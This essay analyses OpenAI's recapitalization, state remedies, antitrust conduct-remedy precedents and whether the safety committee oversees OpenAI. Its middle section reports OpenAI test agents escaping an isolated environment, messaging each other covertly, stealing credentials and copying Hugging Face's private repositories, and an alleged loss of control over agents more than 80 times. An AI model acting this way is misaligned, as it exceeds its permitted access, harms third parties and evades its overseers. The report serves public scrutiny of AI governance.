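Both states' attorneys general kept their general powers over charities when they agreed not to object to the recapitalization. California can also go to court to enforce its memorandum with the Foundation. The available remedies depend on what the state can prove.

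| Possible action | What would justify it | What the charity could regain |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the 2025 agreement | OpenAI or the Foundation breaks its terms | The full use of powers it still has |
| Remove directors, or have a court appoint a monitor or receiver | Serious misconduct or breach of duty | More independent oversight |
| Recover money or shares | The charity received too little because of a breach of duty | A larger stake in the company |
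| Ask a court to undo the recapitalization | An unlawful transaction, or important facts that OpenAI withheld | Some or all of its old rights |

California has used some of these powers against other charities. After financial misconduct at the J. Paul Getty Trust, which runs the Getty museums, the state had an independent monitor oversee it. In 2018, after a jury found against Wounded Warriors Support Group, a court removed its directors and appointed a receiver to take over. Musk cited both cases to support the remedies he sought, but they are better evidence of what the attorney general can do.

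The OpenAI Foundation's main weakness is its dependence on the company, so a monitor might help it more than another change to its legal rights. A court could appoint a monitor to check what managers told the board, or replace directors who had breached their duties. Either step would strengthen the Foundation's practical control without affecting investors' shares.

Undoing the recapitalization would be much harder. A state would have to explain why it accepted the deal and then changed its mind. The Blue Cross regulators managed this, but they had approved only a first step and had never settled what the charities owed the public. California and Delaware examined OpenAI's final terms and negotiated concessions. Unless OpenAI misled the states, a judge would have good reason to hold them to their decision.

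If the charity received too little, that would be easier to repair, because a court could order a payment or a transfer of shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, another five percentage points of the company would be worth about $43 billion. The state would still have to prove that someone had breached a duty, and the advice from Delaware's investment bank would be important evidence of whether the original price was fair.

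According to Aguilar and Bracy, California has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, and it may already be looking for such evidence. Its attorney general can demand documents and testimony that outsiders can't get, including the old profit caps and the terms of the Foundation's warrant. But an open investigation doesn't mean the state has found a breach. The investigation is also separate from OpenAI's own request in April 2026, which asked California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

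California probably has until 2035 to sue over the recapitalization itself. But investors and partners will keep making commitments in the meantime, so even if the state sues on time, a court could decide that money is the only practical remedy.

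## Do conditions work when the old structure is not restored?

California and Delaware let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead in return for written concessions. Regulators often accept similar conditions when they are unwilling to block or undo a merger, but these have a poor record when they require a company to act against its own interests. OpenAI's conditions are more likely to work than most because some give the Foundation powers it can use without going to court. A year later, though, the public can mainly confirm that the easier conditions are being met, and knows little about whether the Foundation really oversees safety.

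### Why companies get around conduct rules

Selling a business removes a company's incentive to favor it, but a company that keeps the business and promises not to favor it would still profit from doing so. Kwoka and Valletti see this remaining incentive as the basic weakness of conduct remedies, because the company can act on it in many ways and the agency can observe few of them.

Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $10 million, and the agency has a 20% chance of noticing and proving the violation. A $10 million fine then costs the company only $2 million on average, so it gains by breaking the rule. More generally, a violation is profitable on average whenever *G* > *pF*, where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of having to pay and *F* is the fine. In this example, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the company.

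Most of the practical problems with conduct rules reduce *p*. The company knows its own technology and contracts, while the agency relies on the company's reports and customers' complaints. Loose wording gives the company an arguable defense even if the agency finds out what it did. Better monitoring raises *p*, but someone has to pay for it as long as the rule lasts. Divestiture reduces *G* instead. An independent business has little to gain from helping its former parent, so the agency has less need to watch it.

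A company can also comply in a way that changes very little. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. It ordered Google to treat rival services equally but let it choose the method. Google auctioned places in a shopping box and let its own shopping unit bid. Rivals paid Google for the places they won, but when Google's unit won, the money stayed within the company. The unit was supposed to make a profit on its bids, but Kwoka and Valletti write that following the money was impossible in practice. Google was winning most of the auctions when they wrote in 2021.

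### Ticketmaster and Live Nation

Live Nation, the largest American concert promoter, merged with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, in 2010. The merged company could withhold concerts from venues that used another ticket seller, so the Department of Justice allowed the merger on the condition that a venue's access to Live Nation's events would not depend on whether it used Ticketmaster.

Ticketmaster interpreted the condition as a ban on withholding all of Live Nation's events, which left it free to withhold one or a few. Suppose an arena hosts 20 Live Nation concerts a year and switches to a cheaper ticket seller, and Live Nation then moves five of the concerts across town. On Ticketmaster's reading, this does not break the condition, because the arena still gets the other 15. According to Kwoka and Valletti, this reading effectively nullified the condition for nine years, and the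 company paid no penalty for it.

In 2020, the department closed the gap in the wording and extended the condition by five and a half years. It also added an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million per violation. Four years later, it joined a large group of states in suing to break up the company.

The department settled in March 2026, a week into the trial. Under the terms reported in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster but sell 13 venues, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years and cap Ticketmaster's fees at 15% in Live Nation's amphitheaters. The ban on retaliating against venues would run for another eight years.

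Six states joined the settlement, while 33 states and the District of Columbia continued the case, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*. On April 15, the jury found for the remaining plaintiffs on every claim. It concluded that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing at major concert venues and that fans had paid $1.72 too much per ticket.

Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust trial* quotes the company's estimate that damages will be less than $150 million before the law triples them. At $1 million per violation, the department would have needed to prove about 150 violations to offset a gain of about that size. Not all of the overcharge came from breaking the merger condition, but the penalty was clearly small for a company of this size.

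The Justice Department argues that its settlement frees artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, as Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports. Speed is an advantage, since appeals against a break-up could last into 2028, 18 years after the merger, but the 2010 conditions also took effect quickly.

Live Nation's competitors want the judge to reject the settlement. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports an estimate by AEG, a rival promoter and ticket seller, that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 events a year at major venues, and that only about 170 more would open to competitors. AEG has an interest in a tougher remedy, so its figures deserve some caution. SeatGeek, another ticket seller, described offering venues "retaliation insurance" in case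 they lost Live Nation shows by switching, and a ban on retaliation does little for venues that are still too afraid to switch.

A conduct remedy also depends on the government staying willing to enforce it. ABC News' *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO* (2026) reports that the two men talked in the weeks before the department settled. The conversation shows why the states might hesitate to rely on federal enforcement for eight years, though it doesn't prove why the department changed course.

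As of late November 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian had yet to decide whether the settlement served the public interest, and Live Nation was asking him to overturn the verdict. If the verdict stands, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, and the states will ask him to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. Live Nation expects the result to be close to the federal settlement.

### Microsoft's missing documentation

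In 2000, a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. An appeals court overturned the break-up order in 2001 but upheld much of the case against the company. That November, the Department of Justice agreed to a settlement that set rules for Microsoft's conduct instead.

One rule required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with servers. Competitors needed these protocols to make server software that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft had to write the technical documentation within the first three years of a five-year order.

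Microsoft was making little progress, so the court had its own committee of technical experts draw up a plan and timetable. As the three-year deadline approached, Microsoft asked for two more years. The department and other companies accused it of stalling. Microsoft replied that it was having trouble "finding and hiring competent employees" for such specialized work.

A year later, the department agreed to another two-year extension. Microsoft missed that deadline too. The department and the outside companies then accepted the documentation as "substantially complete", although hundreds of technical problems remained. The order ended nine and a half years after the settlement.

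Microsoft's excuse may have been partly true. Documenting protocols that engineers had developed over many years is difficult, and good engineers would probably have preferred to build new products. But the company was unusually well placed to hire such engineers, and it stood to lose server sales if the documentation was good. An outsider could see that the work was late but not how hard Microsoft was trying, and even a committee of experts could not write the documents for the company.

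Each time Microsoft missed a deadline, the department had two poor options. It could ask a judge to punish the company, which would mean proving that Microsoft could have worked faster, or it could grant more time. Granting time was easier, but the longer the process went on, the less useful the documentation was to competitors whose customers had already chosen Microsoft's servers.

### OpenAI's first year, clause by clause

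In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 provisions of its agreements with California and Delaware. It rated the company compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had no public evidence of a breach. It rated the remaining four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

The group opposed the restructuring. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Tyler Whitmer, one of the review's authors, as a lawyer for organizations now suing OpenAI and four other AI developers. But the review credits OpenAI where the evidence is good, and it is the most detailed public account. The table below updates it to early December 2026.

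| Condition | Record so far | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | Still in San Francisco | Yes |
| The Foundation holds Class N stock and appoints the company's directors | It still does | Yes |
| The company and the Foundation share an unchanged mission | No change announced since the restructuring | Yes |
| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter | Still on its website | Yes |
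| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Yes |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least annually | None found | Yes |
| Foundation directors owe their duties to the mission and the public | No change announced | Partly |
| The Foundation holds its charitable assets in California | No sign of a breach | Partly |
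| Major changes need the Foundation's written consent | No sign of a breach | Partly |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the certificate, but critics doubt that it happens in practice | Partly |
| The Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval | The committee exists, but the contract is private | Partly |
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and observes the company's | Zico Kolter remains chair; his attendance is private | Partly |
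| The committee can require safeguards and stop releases | Two formal requests for delay | Partly |
| The company continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | New protections, but also lawsuits | Partly |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee; critics question others' outside interests | Partly |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | No known oversight staff | No |
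| The company has conflict policies and three committees of independent directors | No public confirmation | No |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Private | No |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | No known change that required it | No |
| Directors on both boards take annual training | No public confirmation | No |

OpenAI appears to have met five of the six conditions that the public can readily check. One of those is disputed. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI removed references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain considers the mission unchanged.

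The three conditions that Not For Private Gain rated potentially noncompliant are harder to check. They concern putting the mission first on safety, supplying the Foundation with staff, and having independent directors. Critics may suspect the worst about what they can't see, but companies also have more reason to keep promises when everyone would notice a breach.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on its mission. The report was due around the end of October, a year after the recapitalization, but if "annually" means once in each calendar year, OpenAI still has a few weeks. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how the safety committee had used its authority, what staff the committee had and when managers told it about incidents. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission,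 so OpenAI could comply without answering any of these questions.

### What the safety committee did

When California announced its agreement with OpenAI, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role". He said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that much would depend on who served on it and how active they were.

The best evidence of the committee's activity is Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that, besides the two formal requests to delay a model, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Kolter has direct knowledge of the committee's work, and his testimony shows that it is more than a formality.

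The testimony does not identify the models the committee delayed, or give the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Judging how strict the committee is also requires the number of releases it reviewed, since two delays among five would suggest a much stricter committee than two among 50. The public learned of the delays because Musk, a former donor, happened to sue. His case failed to restore any of the charity's old powers, but it revealed more about how the new conditions work than any reporting requirement had.

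The harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI realized its own models were behind the attack about a week after it happened, following Hugging Face's public disclosure.

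The committee's power to stop a release was of little use here because the agents were running on experimental models in a test. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have ordered safer testing if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined in September (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

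Managers had not noticed the attack, so they could not have reported it, but they did know about the suspicious activity in June and the server crash in July. If they kept these from the committee, the conditions failed because it lacked information, and the remedy is better access and more staff. If they told the committee and it let the tests continue, it misjudged the risk, and the remedy is different directors or more expert advice.

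### Staff, directors and conflicts of interest

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced mainly run its grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

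Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation has no obligation to conduct, but his description still leaves out the job that the attorneys general bargained for. The company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, but someone has to ask for them. If the directors think of the Foundation as a grantmaker, they may ask for very little, and the condition could then achieve nothing even if the company fully complies.

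Christiano's appointment is the most encouraging development. At OpenAI, he helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, and he later founded a research center that studies whether AI models could threaten human control. He joined the Foundation's board on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, and also serves on the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company looking for a compliant director would probably not have chosen him, whatever OpenAI's motives for the timing.

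The other nine directors still sit on both boards. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July and run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, fellow director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all had personal stakes in Cerebras.

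Such interests don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, and OpenAI may well have needed the chips. But the company's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence, so the party that has to comply with the condition is also the first to interpret it, as with Ticketmaster's promise.

The safety committee depends on employees as well as directors. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the letter gives only the researchers' side. If employees are now afraid to raise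 concerns, the committee will hear less from the people most likely to notice a problem.

The conditions do not cover many of OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, but none of the 20 conditions requires it to keep a particular team. In May, OpenAI also published a narrower safety framework to comply with Californian and European law. That framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to others, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The older framework is still in force, and OpenAI promised in August to strengthen it.

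### OpenAI's account and California's lawsuit

OpenAI says it has responded seriously to the attack. It published a technical report in August and announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also slowed some training while it added safeguards, and said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

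Outside assessors could supply much of the information that the public and the Foundation lack. But OpenAI invited them voluntarily and could presumably stop, so the program is a policy rather than a structural commitment.

OpenAI reported in March that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on areas such as medical research and AI resilience, about 25 times what it gave in 2025. Outsiders can verify grants much more easily than oversight, and grants also bring better publicity.

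When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted OpenAI's recapitalization, he said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He also promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

Thirteen months later, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company, on the same day that OpenAI announced its outside assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and knowingly testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's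 reply that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The state brought its claims under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the 2025 agreement. That may have been easier, because to prove a breach of the safety condition, California would probably have to show what directors considered when they made a decision. A misleading statement about safety is already public, so the state can compare it with what OpenAI did.

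The complaint also shows how hard OpenAI is to monitor, even for an official with subpoena power. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI describes its cooperation very differently. But if the attorney general can't get a full list of incidents, the public is unlikely to be able to judge whether directors put safety first.

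The penalties could be too small to change much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring safer practices, which would probably matter more.

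### Are these really conduct remedies?

OpenAI's conditions include both rules of conduct and control rights. The requirements to publish reports, train directors and protect teenagers are ordinary rules of conduct. The Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors is a control right, and the Foundation can use it without proof of a violation. The safety committee's power to halt a release is similar, although it comes from a contract.

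These control rights avoid some of the problems in the Ticketmaster and Microsoft cases. The Foundation can dismiss a director it no longer trusts without having to find a violation, interpret the wording and persuade a judge, as the Justice Department had to. Its rights also do not expire, whereas the Microsoft order and the Live Nation conditions ran for fixed terms that the government had to renegotiate.

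An antitrust agency may be badly informed, but it doesn't own a large stake in the business it regulates or share most of its directors with it. OpenAI's charity does both, which gives it an incentive to let the company cut corners, on top of the company's own incentive to do so.

The control rights also depend on a conduct condition, the company's promise to provide staff and resources. This promise is therefore one of the most important of the 20 conditions and one of the hardest to check.

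California's lawsuit could strengthen the rules of conduct but make the Foundation's position more awkward. A judge might order OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor its agents, and would then face the usual difficulties of supervising a company that knows far more than the court. The Foundation is a defendant alongside the company it oversees, so if its safety committee concluded that managers had been reckless in July, it would give the state evidence against both the company and itself.

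## When should regulators act?

Regulators have the most power over a restructuring before it closes, when nobody has paid for the new shares, but that is also when they know least about its effects. The United States faced the same problem with mergers for decades before Congress decided that the government should usually act early. Whether regulators should do the same with AI companies depends on how likely they are to be able to fix problems later and how much harm they would do by wrongly blocking a restructuring.

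### El Paso and the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

In the 1950s, El Paso Natural Gas was the only supplier of gas to California. A smaller company, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, wanted to sell its spare gas there, so El Paso bought the company. The Department of Justice sued, and seven years later the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up Pacific Northwest "without delay". The divestiture took another ten years. Baer (1996), who then ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, cites an estimate that El Paso made $10 million a year while it kept its rival, or about $170 million over the 17 years.

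A lawyer who handled the case for the government thought the divestiture had worked in the end, but the western gas market had stayed uncompetitive for a decade after the Supreme Court's ruling. The case went to the Supreme Court eight times. The United States calls the case "not untypical" in its note to the OECD.

Congress found that the average case against a completed merger took five to six years. The buyer kept the profits in the meantime, so it had a strong incentive to close the deal quickly and prolong the litigation. *Litigating the Remedy* (Haar, 2024) quotes a Senate committee's complaint that "every day of delay means another day of illegal profits". The committee also found that the business the buyer finally sold was often an "empty shell".

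Companies sometimes closed a deal before the government knew about it, in what was called a midnight merger. Between 1956 and 1971, the government challenged 167 mergers but sought a preliminary injunction in only 50 of them. It won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period, so its main problem was winning too late. Even the few successes in Elzinga's study of early divestitures mostly support acting early. According to Baer, the government had stopped three of the four mergers involved before they closed. In the fourth, the buyer had acquired shares rather than assets.

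The FTC introduced its own merger notice program in 1969 but had no power to make companies wait, so they could report a merger and close it before the staff had finished reviewing it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added a waiting period, usually 30 days, for large mergers. If an agency asks for more information during that time, the companies can't close until they have substantially complied and a further waiting period has passed. Companies therefore have a reason to hand over evidence quickly before a merger closes and to take their time afterward.

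Baer compares El Paso with a case from 1995. Questar, the only company transporting gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its only potential competitor there. The FTC found that Questar had already cut prices for some large customers to stop them from switching. The companies abandoned the deal when the agency decided to go to court, and the whole matter took months. The two cases are similar enough for the comparison to be fair, though Baer was praising his own agency's work.

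Agencies can still challenge completed mergers, but they now challenge them much less often. According to a note to the OECD from its business advisory committee, 47 of the 666 American merger enforcement actions since 2001, or about 7%, involved completed mergers.

### Two models of early and late review

Kwoka and Valletti's *Confronting Consummated Mergers* includes a model of when an agency should intervene. Acting before a merger is cheaper and easier but relies on a prediction. Acting afterwards draws on better information, but the remedy costs more and may fail. Kwoka and Valletti explain that late action is useful only if the remedy is effective and affordable. An agency that can't count on such a remedy should block more mergers in advance, including some it is less sure about.

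Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011), in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, work through the mathematics of a similar choice. In their model, a merger is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise, and the regulator finds out which after one period. Suppose a good merger brings society a benefit of *H* per year, a bad one does harm of *L* per year, and undoing a merger costs *k*. If *n* years remain after the first, allowing the merger and undoing it if it turns out badly is worth

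*q*(*n* + 1)*H* − (1 − *q*)(*L* + *k*).

Suppose a merger has a 40% chance of being good, *H* and *L* are both 10, *k* is 5, and four years remain after the first. A regulator who had to decide once and for all would block the merger, because its expected value over the five years is −10. But allowing it and reviewing it after a year is worth 20 − 9 = 11, so being able to reverse a decision can make a risky merger worth trying.

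This result assumes that undoing the merger always works and that the company goes ahead despite the risk of a reversal. In the model, a merger that reduces competition can be the most profitable for the company, so a regulator who undoes harmful mergers may leave the company with only the mergers it regrets. Some companies would then never attempt a merger that would have been good for society on average. Ottaviani and Wickelgren conclude that a regulator sometimes does better by promising not to revisit a merger.

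The threat of a later review can also improve a company's behavior. A merged company might keep its prices low for a year to avoid a break-up. Customers benefit, but if good and bad companies both do this, the regulator learns nothing from watching them. A restructured AI company that expected a review after two years might answer all its charity's questions until the review was over. The regulator could then mistake this cooperation for evidence that the new structure worked.

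### A worked example

Neither model gives a regulator a number to use, but an invented example shows how much the decision to act depends on the chance of repair. Suppose a change to a company's structure is harmful with probability *p*. A harmful change does 100 units of damage, 20 of them before anyone can repair it. Attempting a repair adds 10 units and succeeds with probability *s*. Blocking a harmless change does 40 units of damage, perhaps because the company loses investment.

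Allowing the change causes an average loss of *p* × (30 + 80(1 − *s*)), where 30 is the early damage plus the cost of the repair and 80 is the damage that continues if the repair fails. Blocking the change causes an average loss of (1 − *p*) × 40.

| Chance that the change is harmful | Loss from blocking | Loss from allowing, if repair works 20% of the time | If repair works 50% of the time | If repair works 80% of the time |
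|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 18.8 | 14 | 9.2 |
| 30% | 28 | 28.2 | 21 | 13.8 |
| 40% | 24 | 37.6 | 28 | 18.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 47 | 35 | 23 |

At a 30% chance of harm, blocking the proposal is better only if the repair would work less than about 21% of the time. At a 40% chance, that threshold rises to about 63%. Few regulators could tell a 30% risk from a 40% risk, so two sensible officials could easily disagree about the same proposal.

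Kwoka and Valletti found that at most 56% of remedies for completed mergers succeeded. At that success rate, the regulator in this example should block any change with more than a 38% chance of harm. But the rate is a poor forecast for an AI company, where the chance of repair differs between parts of the same restructuring. A regulator should be stricter about removing a profit cap, which is hard to restore, than about rewording a mission clause, even if both seem equally likely to do harm.

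### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the regulator always notices the harm and can prove it. Suppose it can do both only half the time, and the harm otherwise reaches the full 100. If repairs succeed 56% of the time, the regulator should then block changes with more than a 33% chance of being harmful, down from 38%. Harm from weak oversight is especially hard to detect, because outsiders can't see what a charity's board would have done with better information.

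Regulators can also investigate before deciding. If a change has a 40% chance of being harmful and a 50% chance of repair, blocking it loses 24 and allowing it loses 28. If the regulator could investigate first and correctly identify 80% of harmful changes and 80% of harmless ones, acting on the results would lose an average of 5.6 from harmful changes it allowed and 4.8 from harmless ones it blocked, or 10.4 in total. Investigating is therefore better than blocking immediately if the loss from delay is less than 13.6 (24 minus 10.4). A waiting period can therefore be worthwhile even if the regulator allows most changes.

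Blocking a governance change is also easier to reverse than the example implies, because the company can propose a better plan. OpenAI did this in 2025 after its first proposal met resistance.

The size of the harm matters most and is the hardest to estimate. If the harm were ten times as great, with the other losses unchanged and repairs working 56% of the time, the regulator should block any change with more than about a 7% chance of being harmful. Someone who thinks weak governance could contribute to an AI catastrophe might consider even that too lenient. But a regulator could justify blocking almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster, and blocking a change also has risks, such as helping competitors that have no charitable mission.

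### Four points at which to act

An AI company usually changes its structure in stages, each of which commits more people to the new arrangement.

| Decision | What becomes harder afterwards | What a regulator could require beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a conversion | Little, until outsiders act on it | Notice, financial terms and a reason for each lost right |
| Signing a funding round that depends on the conversion | Refusing the change without costing the company money | A copy of the conditions, and time to finish the review |
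| Listing on a stock exchange | Taking value from shareholders who bought in good faith | A clear statement of the charity's powers and any open investigation |
| Amending the charter later | Recovering the right that the amendment removed | A waiting period long enough to investigate |

Delaware acted at the first of these points. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of OpenAI on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the planned conversion. OpenAI published its proposal that December. According to the agreement signed by the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI gave notice of the final recapitalization on October 10 and 13, 2025, about two weeks before it closed. A state that waited for that notice would have started its review a year later than Delaware did.

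Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status more than a year before CNBC reported the change. This resembled a midnight merger, except that no law required xAI to tell a regulator in advance. A less famous company might make such a change without anyone noticing.

Regulators can easily overlook funding rounds because selling shares is ordinary business. But OpenAI's investors first made their money conditional on a restructuring in the same month that Jennings opened her review, and SoftBank added a larger condition the following March. If regulators had then refused the restructuring, OpenAI would have lost money it was counting on. If AI companies had to report such conditions when they signed them, regulators could at least object before the companies spent the money.

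The 21-day notice rule in OpenAI's agreement with California covers neither conditional funding rounds nor stock market listings. The company may already have promised investors a change by the time the charity has to give notice of it. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so the attorneys general still have time to ask for earlier notice.

### Notice, waiting periods and staged closings

Twenty-one days is enough time to read a proposed amendment but probably not to investigate a complicated one. Delaware's review of the recapitalization took 384 days. Merger investigations can take about as long. The App Association, a technology industry group, reports in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) that significant American investigations averaged 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. Dechert, the law firm behind those figures, expects some improvement. Its *DAMITT 2025 Review*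 puts the average for deals announced in 2025 at 9.3 months.

A short notice period that regulators can extend would suit AI companies better than a long wait for every change. Regulators don't open even an initial investigation into most notified mergers, so the waiting period is a small burden on the companies' owners. California could ask for the right to extend its notice period while it waits for documents, which would give OpenAI the same reason as merging companies to provide them promptly.

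Waiting does more harm if the company needs money immediately. A staged closing could help. Suppose an AI company wants to raise $10 billion by selling uncapped shares. Investors pay now and receive notes. If the regulator approves the new structure within a year, the notes turn into uncapped shares, and otherwise they turn into capped ones. The company gets the $10 billion either way, and nobody owns an uncapped share until the review is over.

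Investors would want a discount for the risk. If they expect a 20% chance of refusal and think a capped share is worth 10% less, a fair discount is 2%, or $200 million. That could be a reasonable price for keeping both outcomes possible. But the terms of OpenAI's 2024 round suggest that some investors would rather have their money back than own capped shares. A company short of cash may have to accept their conditions.

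The company could also have a duty to keep the old rights usable during the review, much as a hold-separate order keeps a merged business intact. It would have to preserve the charity's staff and access to information and keep a record of each investor's profit cap. Any major contract it signed during the review would need a clause setting out what happens if the regulator refuses the change. At OpenAI, this could have meant keeping the exclusion for AGI in Microsoft's license until the states had finished their reviews. Keeping the rights usable is much easier than rebuilding them years later, although it can't stop employees from becoming attached to the new terms.

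Attorneys general could use their existing powers to seek most of these arrangements from a charity. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to protect because Anthropic isn't controlled by a charity, and no public official has a similar duty to review changes to the Trust. A legislature could require any large AI company, whatever its legal form, to give notice before removing a structural commitment.

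Regulators would have to decide which companies and governance changes to review. Calvani and Hedge (2020, *Antitrust*) describe the same problem with mergers: a low threshold catches more harmful deals but also forces more harmless ones through an expensive review. The problem should be smaller for AI companies, since few have structural commitments and those that do rarely try to remove them.

### Objections to acting early

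The App Association warns that review delays may lead companies to abandon a merger, whatever its merits. The association represents technology businesses that benefit from faster reviews, but the danger is real for an AI company whose computing bills are due. A deadline for the regulator would reduce the risk, as long as the company couldn't use up the time by withholding documents.

Businesses also want to know that a decision is final. The business committee told the OECD that the fear of a forced sale years later, possibly at a steep discount, could deter even very beneficial mergers. It wanted agencies to reopen a reviewed merger only if the notice was missing, misleading or seriously wrong. For mergers too small to require notice, it favored a time limit, which was then one year in Canada and three in Australia.

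Legal certainty is a better argument against late review than against early review. The committee itself preferred systems that make companies wait for a decision before closing a deal, provided the requirements were reasonable. An AI company might accept a longer wait if the state promised not to reopen the decision without evidence of deception or a broken commitment. That promise would be a large concession, because the technology changes so fast that an honest forecast could prove badly wrong within two years.

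Forecasts are a weak point of early review in general. *A Proposal to Invigorate Ex Post Merger Policy* argues that agencies should be more willing to challenge deals they have already reviewed, because predictions about mergers are often wrong. Former FTC chairman Timothy Muris and Jonathan Nuechterlein disagree. Calvani and Hedge summarize their concern that officials who know they will get another chance may put off difficult decisions. Muris and Nuechterlein also object that a company could become liable for a merger that was harmless when it closed.

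In May 2025, Obsolete predicted that OpenAI's charity would receive tens of billions of dollars for giving up the profit caps. It received a stake worth $130 billion, mostly because the company's value had risen sharply. A regulator who had fixed a dollar amount that May could have left the charity with far too little. A percentage stake adjusts automatically, and a warrant can add more if the company does extremely well. Regulators can use such terms to settle the price, which depends on the company's future, and refuse a change outright only when it would give up rights that are hard to recover.

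A company can also threaten to leave the state. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives told The Wall Street Journal that they might move the company out of California if the restructuring failed. The threat may have been weaker than it sounded, because many of OpenAI's researchers would have had to move too, and Delaware would still have supervised the charity. But a state that fears losing thousands of jobs may settle for less than the law allows. States can reduce this pressure by cooperating, since a company gains little by leaving one state if the other keeps the same conditions.

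### Did early action work at OpenAI?

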